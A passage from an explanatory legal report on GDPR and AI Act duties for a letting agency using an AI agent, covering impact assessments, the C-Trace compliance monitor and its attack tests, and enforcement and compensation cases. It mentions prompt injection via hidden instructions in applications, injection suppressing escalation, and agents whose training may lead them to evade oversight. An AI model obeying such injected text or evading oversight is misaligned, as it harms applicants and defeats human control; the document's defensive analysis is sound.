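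This right is wider than the GDPR's in that the decision need not be solely automated. A job applicant could use it even if a manager had carefully studied the agent's ranking. But it covers fewer kinds of decision, because Annex III includes recruitment and creditworthiness assessments but not the letting of private flats as such. The agency's agent might fall under Annex III if it assesses whether applicants can afford the rent, which is arguably a creditworthiness assessment. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so applicant 22 would normally rely on the GDPR.

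It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the AI Act. According to the law firm Legance (2026), the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 that the obligations for Annex III systems would apply from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the new dates also cover Article 26(11), under which deployers must tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 16 June.

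Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so it is unconfirmed whether its date moved with them. A deployer could argue that the right has little effect before the rules on high-risk systems apply. The GDPR's right has applied since 2018, regardless of when Article 86 takes effect.

### An explanation for applicant 22

The agency could answer applicant 22 in about a page. The rent is 1,100 euros, and she earns 3,450 euros a month.

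| Part of the answer | What the agency could write |
|---|---|
| How it decided | "An AI agent recommended rejecting your application. An employee confirmed a list of 50 rejections without opening your documents." |
| Data used | "The agent used your application, your payslip and a letter from your former landlord. We enclose copies of your data and of the agent's notes about you." |
| Criteria | "We asked for an income of at least 3,300 euros and for references showing that an applicant is reliable. You met the income requirement." |
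| Main reason | "The agent classed you as unreliable. The landlord's remark that you complained twice about the heating appears to have been decisive." |
| Effect of a change | "We repeated the assessment 20 times with this remark and 20 times without it. The agent rejected you 18 times and 3 times." |
| Uncertainty | "The agent's results vary, and we cannot rule out that other details in your documents also played a part." |
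| Recipients | The names of the software company, the US model company and the email host |
| What she can do | "You can ask an employee to review your application, send us your comments, contest the decision, have errors corrected or complain to the data protection authority." |

The agency should consider the landlord's rights too before enclosing his letter, and remove anything that concerns only him. His opinion of applicant 22 is her personal data, so the agency would need a good reason to withhold it.

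The answer is uncomfortable for the agency because complaining about broken heating does not make someone an unreliable tenant. It also gives applicant 22 a specific reason to contest, which "your application was unsuccessful" would not.

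## Assessment before use and checks while the agent runs

If the letting agency had tested its AI agent on a few invented references before using it, it might have noticed that the agent counted complaints about heating against applicants. Applicant 22 lost a flat over one such complaint. The GDPR calls for this kind of checking before the agent makes its first tool call. Controllers must keep a record of their processing (Article 30), build data protection into the systems they choose (Article 25) and, where the risk is likely to be high, assess it in writing (Article 35).

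### Records and default settings

The Article 30 record lists the purposes, the groups of people, the types of data, the recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it also gives deletion periods and security measures. An organisation with fewer than 250 employees is exempt only if its processing is occasional, is unlikely to put people at risk, and involves no special category data or criminal convictions. A letting agency handles applications all year, so even a small one isn't exempt. In May 2025 the Commission proposed that organisations with fewer than 750 employees should need records only for high-risk processing. It is unconfirmed whether this has become law, but an agency whose AI agent needs an impact assessment would have to keep a record either way.

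The AEPD expects controllers to update the record when an agent replaces traditional means. The letting agency would list the software company and the US model company as recipients, and add the transfer to the US and a deletion period for the agent's notes.

Article 25 applies both when the controller chooses the means of processing and during the processing itself. By default, a system may process only the data each purpose requires, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can access them. If the supplier ships the agent with long-term memory switched on and access to the whole mailbox, the agency has to change those settings before use.

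### When an impact assessment is compulsory

Article 35(3) names three cases that always require an impact assessment:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of special category data or data on criminal convictions
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Other processing needs an assessment if it is likely to result in a high risk. National regulators publish lists of examples, and guidelines from 2017 add nine criteria. Processing that meets two of the criteria usually needs an assessment. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) repeats the nine criteria. They give very different results for two agents the agency might use.

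| Criterion | Agent that shortlists tenants | Agent that only books viewings |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | No |
| Automated decisions with significant effects | Yes, unless an employee really decides | No |
| Systematic monitoring | No | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, including bank statements | No, if it sees only names and times |
| Large scale | No, with 60 applicants | No |
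| Matching or combining datasets | Yes, the mailbox, tenant database and credit scores | No |
| Vulnerable people | Perhaps, where flats are scarce | Perhaps |
| New technology | Yes | Yes |
| Can keep people from a service or contract | Yes | No |

The first agent meets at least five criteria even if an employee makes every decision, so the agency needs an assessment. The second agent meets only one criterion clearly. This fits the AEPD's view that agents are a new technology but do not require an impact assessment in every case. A controller that already has an assessment for the activity should review it when adding an agent.

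Under Article 35(7), the assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting the processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply, and can take six more in complex cases.

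The EDPB published its common DPIA template in April 2026 with a plain-language explainer, according to its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). Consultation ran until 9 June. The EDPB says national regulators will then adopt the final version, either as their only template or as a model that national templates must fit. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a law firm's commentary, advises companies to compare the template with their own forms now because it may become mandatory. It is unconfirmed whether a final version has appeared.

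The template distinguishes threats that arise when processing works as planned from those caused by accidents, errors and attacks, a distinction that suits agents well. A hidden instruction in an application belongs in the second group. The search that opened 140 messages belongs in the first, because the agent did exactly what its settings allowed. An agency that treated the assessment purely as a security exercise would miss that threat.

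### Why a single assessment goes out of date

An assessment describes a system at one moment, but an agent's behaviour can change without anyone reprogramming it. The agent may save new notes, its supplier may replace the model, or a tool may start returning different fields. Nannini and colleagues add that the number of possible paths grows too fast to test them all. An agent with *k* tools can take up to *kⁿ* paths in *n* steps. With five tools, the letting agency's agent could take up to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, paths in a ten-step task.

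They make this argument about the AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems must show before sale that the system meets the requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly object that the Act assumes that risk profiles stay fairly stable after deployment. This objection applies less to the GDPR, because Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes, and Article 25 applies throughout the processing. The controller can also assess the worst that the tools permit instead of examining 9.8 million paths. If the mailbox tool opens only the applications folder, for example, the agent cannot follow any path through old repair requests.

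That works only as long as the limits stay the same. Nannini and colleagues note that if an agent can find and connect to new tools on its own, the assessment may describe an outdated set of tools. They recommend saving regular snapshots of the tools, memory and rules, because without them nobody can tell a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the agent opened three messages per applicant in June and nine in September. The snapshots might show that in July it had saved the note "check old correspondence for late rent".

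A revisable assessment for the agency could contain:

- a version number and date, with the model version, tools, standing instructions and memory settings it covers
- the limits the agency relies on, in a form that software can check, such as "no messages from before the advertisement"
- test cases with known correct results, which the agency repeats after each change (the AEPD calls this "golden testing")
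- the events that reopen the assessment, such as a new tool, a model update, changed contract terms, an incident or a failed test
- the name of the person who can suspend the agent.

The EDPB template already has a version log and lists changes to the processing and to the organisational or social context as reasons for a new assessment.

The AEPD wants controllers to decide when updates go live and to be able to reverse them. A small agency cannot control the US company's model, but it can choose a supplier that keeps a model version fixed for a stated period and announces changes. The agency will probably have to run its own tests. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations.

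### An inventory of what the agent can do

An impact assessment can start from the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend. For the letting agency's email tool, an entry might read as follows:

| Part of the inventory | Entry for "send email" |
|---|---|
| Action | Sends text and attachments to any address. Nobody can recall a message once it has left. |
| Data flows | Application details go from the mailbox to the model, and from there into the message. |
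| Connected systems | The software company's service, the US model, the email host and the recipient's system |
| Affected people | The recipient, anyone the text mentions, and an applicant whose employer learns that she plans to move |

Writing "any address" in the first row makes the problem in the last row easy to see. If the agency limits the tool to applicants and the referees they named, the tool can't contact the employer unless the applicant named him as a referee.

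For each tool, the paper suggests asking whether it processes personal data, interfaces with a connected product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each "yes" points to a different law, the first to the GDPR. None of the four questions covers the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, although the paper argues that it applies alongside the GDPR to an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies. It is debatable how far the directive protects messages that have already reached their recipient, but an agency with a mailbox agent should add a fifth question to cover it.

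### The AEPD's measures and the duties they serve

The AEPD lists dozens of measures and warns against accumulating them without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". All the measures below help with data protection by design. The AEPD links only some of them to a particular duty, but the others are fairly easy to match to one.

| Measure | What the letting agency could do | Main duty it serves |
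|---|---|---|
| Limited tool list | Allow five named services and block all others | Data minimisation, and control of processors and transfers |
| Separated memory | Keep each letting in its own compartment | Purpose limitation and storage limitation |
| Input filters | Remove hidden text and medical details before the model receives an email | Security, and the ban on special category data |
| Output filters | Check recipients and attachments before a message leaves | Confidentiality and data minimisation |
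| Reversible actions | Keep the old version when the agent changes a tenant record | Accuracy and integrity |
| Approval points | Have an employee decide on rejections and deletions | The limits on automated decisions, and security |
| Step limits | Stop the agent after 15 tool calls for one applicant | Data minimisation and security |

A list of permitted tools also stops calls to services that the model has invented. The AEPD suggests tailoring the list to the task. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations does not need web access if the organisation already has an up-to-date collection of them.

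Step limits are cruder, because an agent can send all 60 applications to a stranger in one call. The regulator therefore also recommends "circuit breakers", which stop the agent when software detects an endless loop or mass access to data. The agency could count the people affected as well as the steps.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two ways of involving a person. With a checkpoint, the agent always stops at a fixed step, however confident its output seems. With escalation, the agent decides when a case is too uncertain to continue. Escalation saves time, but it is a weak safeguard against errors the model does not detect, and a successful prompt injection could suppress it. The agency should therefore use checkpoints for rejections and could use escalation for unclear payslips.

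They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approved it. A sent email remains sent even if a manager authorised it, whereas a draft is easy to delete. If the agent may only write drafts, the agency needs fewer checks on the agent's earlier steps.

Approval points can slow down the whole task, which tempts organisations to remove them. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the pending decision. While an email to one referee awaits approval, the agent could continue with the other applicants. They also recommend enforcing limits outside the model, because its training may lead it to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this.

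The AEPD wants regular audits of whether human supervision works. Reviewers need authority, training, enough time for each decision, and freedom from pressure to accept the agent's result. They lack that time and freedom if, for example, their manager measures them by rejections per hour.

### C-Trace, a monitor for each step

Most of these measures limit one action at a time, but some duties depend on what happened earlier. For example, emailing a customer an offer may be lawful only if she has already agreed to marketing. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each step against the history of the session.

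C-Trace records the session as a trace, a sequence of events *e₁, e₂, … eₙ*. An event can be a user's message, the agent's reply, a tool call, a tool's result, a consent or an erasure request. The program labels each event with the types of data it contains, *C(e)*, and the purposes it serves, *P(e)*. It finds the data types by searching the text for patterns such as email addresses. It takes the purposes mainly from a policy that the deployer writes beforehand. The policy lists the declared purposes, *D*, and the data types necessary for each one, *N(p)*. It also assigns each tool to a purpose and marks the purposes that rest on legitimate interests, *L*.

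Four rules then apply, written here in slightly simplified notation. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", ∈ "belongs to", ∉ "does not belong to", ⊆ "contains nothing outside", ⋃ "all of these lists together" and ⇒ "requires that".

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | ∀ *eᵢ* that processes personal data, ∀ *p* ∈ *P(eᵢ)*: *p* ∉ *L* ⇒ ∃ *j* < *i* with *eⱼ* = Consent(*p*) | Unless a purpose rests on legitimate interests, consent for it must come before the data are used. |
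| Purpose limitation | ∀ *eᵢ*: *P(eᵢ)* ⊆ *D* | Every purpose must be on the declared list. |
| Data minimisation | ∀ tool calls *eᵢ*: *C(eᵢ)* ⊆ ⋃ *N(p)* for *p* ∈ *P(eᵢ)* | A tool call may contain only data types that at least one of its purposes needs. |
| Erasure | *eᵢ* = Erasure(*s*) and *j* > *i* ⇒ *eⱼ* does not disclose *s* | After a request to erase person *s*, no later event may reveal that person's identifier. |

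If an event satisfies all four rules, C-Trace forwards it. If the event breaks a rule and the deployer has written a suitable correction, such as deleting an unnecessary field, C-Trace redacts the event and checks it again. Otherwise, C-Trace blocks the event. The agent continues with a trace that leaves out blocked events, while a separate audit log keeps everything. Like any other log, the audit log needs a deletion date.

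The paper's main example is Shopper, an online shop's customer service agent. Its policy declares three purposes. Support and sales may each use an email address and an order number, and marketing may use only an email address. When a customer asks for a refund and gives both details, the agent looks up her order and refunds it, and C-Trace forwards every step. Four further requests lead to violations:

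| The customer's request | What the agent attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She says she agreed to marketing yesterday and wants to sign up. | A marketing email | Blocked. Only the shop's opt-in system can create a consent event, so her claim is not enough. |
| She asks the agent to export her details for analytics. | An export for "analytics" | Blocked, because the shop never declared this purpose. |
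| She supplies her date of birth and identity number for a refund. | A customer lookup that includes both | Redacted if the shop has written a correction, and otherwise blocked |
| She asks for her address after requesting erasure. | A reply that identifies her | Blocked |

### The test results

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on Shopper, an airline agent, a medical agent and a bank's onboarding agent. All four used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which the researchers set not to refuse requests. They ran 400 attack conversations with each agent. Half came from a program that reworded a few requests, for example as role play or with false urgency. The other half began with prompts copied word for word from published attack collections, followed by a request that named a tool. A separate check that did not use C-Trace's rules determined whether each attack had succeeded.

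They compared C-Trace with no protection, a keyword filter that blocks fields such as dates of birth, and Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data. The first four columns below are averages across the agents and attack sets. The last column gives the worst result for any agent when C-Trace missed 10% of the data labels, and counts only attacks that had succeeded without protection.

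| Attack | No protection | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace, perfect labels | C-Trace, 10% of labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of consent | 80% | 78% | 78% | 0% | 10% |
| Undeclared purpose | 60% | 49% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Unnecessary data | 77% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 3% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 43% | 41% | 41% | 0% | 12% |

The keyword filter stopped every attempt to use unnecessary data, but it also blocked 98% of ordinary requests to the bank's agent, which needs dates of birth to verify customers. Presidio raised false alarms in at most 2% of harmless conversations. Neither filter keeps track of earlier events, so both let through most false claims of consent. C-Trace raised no false alarms when all the labels were correct, but false alarms reached 16% for Shopper when the researchers added wrong labels at a rate of 10%.

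The zeros for perfect labels are weak evidence about real use, because a program with flawless labels necessarily catches every breach of its own rules. The results with missing labels are more informative. They worsen quickly, and up to 60% of the attacks on the bank's agent succeeded when half the labels were missing. The purpose rule stayed at zero only because the researchers did not introduce errors into the purpose labels. Such errors are likely in a letting agency, where one mailbox tool serves lettings, repairs and complaints. The attackers also did not adapt their requests after C-Trace blocked them.

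Without protection, the agent passed unnecessary data to a tool in 306 of 400 attacks in which somebody asked it to. C-Trace with perfect labels found no violation in 400 harmless conversations, including 200 designed to look suspicious, mostly by having the user volunteer extra details. This agent therefore rarely misused data unless asked, but its tools had narrow, fixed fields. Neither figure measures how often an agent with access to a whole mailbox would open messages it does not need.

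### What the four rules leave out

The rules were written for a conversation with one customer and have gaps when applied to a mailbox agent. The minimisation rule covers what a tool call contains but not what it returns, so a search for the flat's address passes whether it returns 9 messages or 140. The consent rule does not check whose consent the trace contains, so an applicant's consent could count for her partner. As written, it also accepts consent that the person has since withdrawn. The erasure rule prevents later disclosure but does not confirm that anyone deleted the data.

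Kahani and colleagues describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR and let deployers replace them. A deployer could fix each of these gaps with more detailed labels and rules. The deployer would also have to exempt purposes that rest on a contract, since the formula exempts only legitimate interests.

Legitimate interests are a more basic problem, because C-Trace treats them as a yes-or-no setting chosen in advance. If the letting agency marks "tenant selection" as a legitimate interest and "financial data" as necessary for it, C-Trace would treat reading the partner's salary and saving a note about his betting in the same way, although the partner's interests would probably outweigh the agency's in the case of the note. The balance can also change when the agency adds a safeguard, such as a shorter deletion period, even if the tool call stays the same.

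It makes more sense for a person to weigh the interests in the impact assessment and turn the result into narrower rules than for a second language model to weigh them at each step. The agency could not fully predict or explain that model's judgments either. It could, for example, allow "monthly income of a person moving in" and forbid the agent from saving individual bank transactions. C-Trace could enforce both rules if its labels were precise enough.

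## Enforcement, fines and compensation

If the letting agency's AI agent emails an applicant's documents to a stranger, the supervisory authority can order changes or impose a fine, and the applicant can claim compensation. The agency can rarely defend itself by blaming the agent, though this defence works slightly better against a fine than against a compensation claim.

### What a supervisory authority can do

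Under Article 58(2), an authority can warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the rules, reprimand it for a past infringement, or order it to comply by a deadline. It can also limit or ban processing, order erasure and stop transfers abroad. It can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them.

For a small business, an order from the data protection authority may matter more than a fine. The authority could give the agency 30 days to restrict the agent to the applications folder, or ban the agent from rejecting anyone while 60 people are waiting for an answer.

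Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines:

| Maximum fine | Main rules covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Data protection by design, processor contracts, records, security, breach notification, impact assessments | The agency starts using the agent without the impact assessment it needs. |
| 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The Article 5 principles, lawful bases, special category data, data subjects' rights, transfers abroad, and compliance with the authority's orders | The agent rejects 38 applicants without a real human review. |

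The percentages exceed the fixed sums only above a turnover of 500 million euros, so the fixed sums are the ceilings for a letting agency. They are far more than it could pay, but each fine must also be proportionate. The authority must consider factors such as the number of people affected, the damage, and whether the company cooperated. For a minor infringement, it can issue a reprimand instead.

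### Whether "the agent did it" is a defence

The leading judgment on fault is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) (C-807/21), which concerned a German property group with about 163,000 flats. The group kept tenants' identity documents and their tax, social security and health insurance data in an electronic archive. In 2017 Berlin's data protection authority told it to delete the documents by the end of the year, and the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. After a second inspection in March 2019, the authority fined it 14,385,000 euros and imposed 15 smaller fines of 3,000 to 17,000 euros for keeping the data of individual tenants.

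A Berlin court stopped the case because German law required the authority to first attribute the infringement to an identified individual. The Court of Justice rejected that requirement. A company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management did not know about them. This matters for AI agents because there may be no employee who chose the harmful step.

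But the Court also held that an authority may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An infringement meets this condition if the controller "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise it was breaking the GDPR.

Unpredictability is a weak defence for a deployer that knew its agent was unpredictable and still gave it an unrestricted email tool. The deployer could argue that it was unaware of what the agent would do, but the relevant conduct in that case is people's decision to use the agent without limits.

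The argument could succeed in a narrower situation. Suppose the agency limited the email tool to approved addresses, tested the limit and watched for errors, but a hidden and previously unreported fault in the software company's service let one message go to another address. The agency might be able to show that it was not negligent, in which case the authority could not fine it. The authority could still order it to switch off the tool, because only fines depend on fault. If the agency kept using the tool after the first incident, it would lose this defence for any second one.

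No court is known to have applied the *Deutsche Wohnen* test to an AI agent.

### Italy's three cases

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further than most regulators in using formal powers against AI companies. Its cases against OpenAI, Replika's maker and DeepSeek concern chatbots, and each case now has a different status.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes, including a public information campaign. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training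 before training began, had given people too little information, lacked age checks, and had not carried out the earlier campaign.

The Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. But Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have sent its pending case to Dublin.

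The Garante had argued that it could keep competence over infringements already complete by that date, and that it had passed the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this division. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a change of establishment affects competence until an authority adopts its final decision. It also objected that the division would require a court to examine the merits just to determine which authority was competent.

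That last point is persuasive, but the result lets a company change its regulator after an investigation has begun. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, rejects the court's reasoning on competence and identifies a gap in enforcement when a company launches its product. The gap would close if the DPC took up the same allegations, but no Irish decision on them is known. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm considers the procedural defeat to be, in practice, a defeat on the merits. That is true financially, but no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

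The Garante has replaced the text of its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) with a notice that it has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment. Whether the Garante has appealed is unconfirmed.

The US company Luka runs **Replika**, a chatbot that plays a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it in February 2023 and announced a fine of 5 million euros on 19 May 2025. According to the Garante's press release, Luka had not identified legal bases for its processing by the time of the block, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages although it said it excluded minors. Luka later added age checks, but the Garante still considered them deficient. The EDPB's notice also lists breaches of data minimisation and data protection by design.

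The Garante ordered Luka to comply and opened a second investigation, into how Luka trained its model. According to the Garante's press release, an appeal against the fine is pending, and no ruling on the appeal is known.

The Garante questioned the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores and did not fall under the GDPR. On 30 January, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) immediately banned them from processing the data of people in Italy. The website still worked there, which was enough for the GDPR to apply. The Garante's grounds included an English-only privacy policy, unclear legal bases, storage in China without the required safeguards, and no EU representative. The Garante imposed no fine and left its investigation open.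 No later decision is known.

The bans came within days, while the two fines came about 19 and 27 months after the first emergency order. One fine no longer stands, and the other is under appeal. An emergency ban on an agent provider is therefore a more immediate risk than a fine for a company that depends on that provider. The agency should plan how to answer 60 applicants if its agent stops working overnight.

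### No confirmed fine over an AI agent

As of early December 2026, no supervisory authority is known to have fined anyone over an AI agent. The Dutch fine against Uber concerned automated decisions about drivers, and the Italian cases concerned chatbots. Some authorities do not publish all their decisions, so a small fine could have gone unnoticed.

CallSphere's *AI Agents and Privacy* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, claims that the French, Irish and German federal authorities announced the first such fines between 3 and 14 March 2026. No known publication by any of the three supports this. The claim is also odd because Germany's federal authority mainly supervises federal bodies and telecoms companies, while state authorities supervise most other businesses. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the Rome judgment,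 counts only one fine in this field, the one against OpenAI. That count leaves out the Replika fine, either by oversight or because of the appeal, so it does not disprove the claim. Still, companies should not treat the alleged fines as precedents.

Authorities have published only advice on agents. In February 2026 the Dutch authority warned the public about agents with broad access to users' systems. This differs from a formal warning under Article 58, which an authority addresses to a particular controller or processor. France's CNIL and a government advisory council followed with a note on agents and data protection on 20 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026). Both publications make it harder for a deployer to claim later that it could not have known the risks.

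### Supervision by negotiation in Ireland

Much of the Irish Data Protection Commission's work on AI consists of voluntary talks with companies before launch, which it calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". These talks led to commitments from technology companies not to train AI on private messages, announced on 4 December 2026.

The DPC's report of September 2026 draws on about 180 AI products and services that it discussed with companies between 2021 and 2025. A deputy commissioner said in May that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagements with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of those (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision team's "decisions" involved transparency. The DPC calls them recommendations in its own report,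 so the figure does not mean that it found an infringement in 72% of cases. The DPC expects more cases involving agents.

Some companies had a reason to say little, since explaining how their AI detects fraud, for example, may help criminals avoid detection. The DPC nevertheless told controllers that explaining the processing afterwards cannot replace informing people beforehand. A letting agency that explains its AI agent only to applicants who complain would face the same objection.

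The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has many more supervision engagements than formal decisions. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* lists 1,222 engagements in 2025 on all subjects, including 498 with multinational technology companies. The DPC initiated 57% of those 498. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* counts ten final decisions in the same year, with 87 inquiries still open. William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year* counts fifteen decisions summarised in the annual report, and notes that the DPC issued a reprimand in every case where it found an infringement except TikTok's, which ended in a fine of 530 million euros.

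The main argument for supervision is that it can prevent harm, whereas a fine comes afterwards. If the DPC persuades a provider to switch off long-term memory by default before launch, it protects every user and everyone who writes to them. The OpenAI case shows that a fine may also be overturned. The DPC also says that its supervision has significantly improved compliance.

noyb is unimpressed. In September 2025, as PPC Land reports in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), it accused the DPC of having in effect failed for years to enforce the GDPR against large US technology companies, and said that only 0.6% of the fines it had issued had ever been collected. The appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as one of the three commissioners prompted the criticism. Other authorities have found the DPC too lenient as well. In 2021 it had to raise its planned fine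 against WhatsApp, which ended at 225 million euros, after an EDPB decision.

McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts Ireland's total fines since May 2018 at 4.04 billion euros, and nine of the ten highest GDPR fines are Irish, according to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026). The charge that Ireland does not fine companies is therefore hard to sustain. Ireland has collected only a small share of the fines, partly because companies such as TikTok and LinkedIn have appealed. noyb has a stronger point about how long it takes before companies pay.

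Another weakness of supervision is that it can leave little on the public record. A formal decision normally names the company, sets out the facts and the articles it breached, and can go before a court. A negotiated change may appear only as a percentage in a report or a sentence about unnamed companies. The letting agency cannot learn from this what its own provider promised, and an applicant has no finding to use in court. The DPC's report helps by describing recurring problems, but it would help deployers more if the DPC also published its recommendations on each type of agent, with trade secrets removed.

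### Compensation for the people affected

Under Article 82, anyone who has suffered damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the controller or processor without waiting for a regulator to act. The damage can be non-material, such as distress.

The Court of Justice set out the basic conditions for compensation in a case about Austria's postal company (C-300/21, 2023). The company had used statistics to estimate people's political sympathies. One man claimed 1,000 euros because he was offended that it had linked him to a particular party, although it had not passed the estimate on. The Court held that a claimant must prove an infringement, actual damage, and a causal link between the two. But national courts cannot require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness, so a small harm can lead to a small award.

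In the case about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), the Court accepted that fear of future misuse can itself be damage, if the fear is well founded in the circumstances. A month later, in *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024), it held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation. A shop had handed a customer's credit documents to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour, and nobody had shown that this person had read them.

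*Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025) is the closest case to an AI agent emailing the wrong person. A bank employee used a career network to send a message about a job applicant's salary demands to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. The Court held that annoyance or fear about losing control of one's data or about harm to one's reputation can be damage if the person proves these feelings and their negative consequences. The controller's degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation, which is meant to repair harm and not to punish. The GDPR does not give people a right to a court order against future infringements, but national law may.

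Suppose the agent confuses two applicants with the same surname and sends applicant 12's file to applicant 41. The file contains her payslip, a bank statement and a copy of her identity card. Applicant 41 opens the file and reports the mistake three days later. Applicant 12 pays 40 euros for a new identity card, asks her bank to watch for fraud and sleeps badly for two weeks.

- **Infringement.** The agency sent her data to someone who had no right to them. Under *MediaMarktSaturn*, the agency has to prove that its security was appropriate, as it would after a hack. That will be difficult if nothing checked the recipient against the attachment.
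- **Damage.** The 40 euros are easy to prove with a receipt. For her distress, she should keep her messages to the bank and a note of what happened and when. Her fear is better founded than the shop customer's, because a stranger opened documents that are useful for identity fraud.
- **Causal link.** She replaced the card and contacted the bank because of the email. Distress about losing the flat would not count, since the email did not cause it.

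The agency must prove that it was in no way responsible to avoid liability for compensation, whereas the authority must establish fault to impose a fine. After *juris*, blaming the agent would probably not be enough. If the software company also breached its duties as a processor and contributed to the damage, applicant 12 can claim the full sum from either company, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

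National courts set the amount of compensation, and amounts vary. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about 100 euros could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. Thomas Bindl received 400 euros for an unlawful transfer. In the *Quirin* case, the German court of first instance awarded 1,000 euros, but an appeal court rejected the claim for damages. Applicant 12 could plausibly receive a few hundred euros plus the 40 euros for the card.

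One such award would cost the agency little. But if a hidden instruction made the agent send 59 people's files to a stranger, and each person proved damage worth 300 euros, the agency would owe 17,700 euros, before legal costs and any fine.
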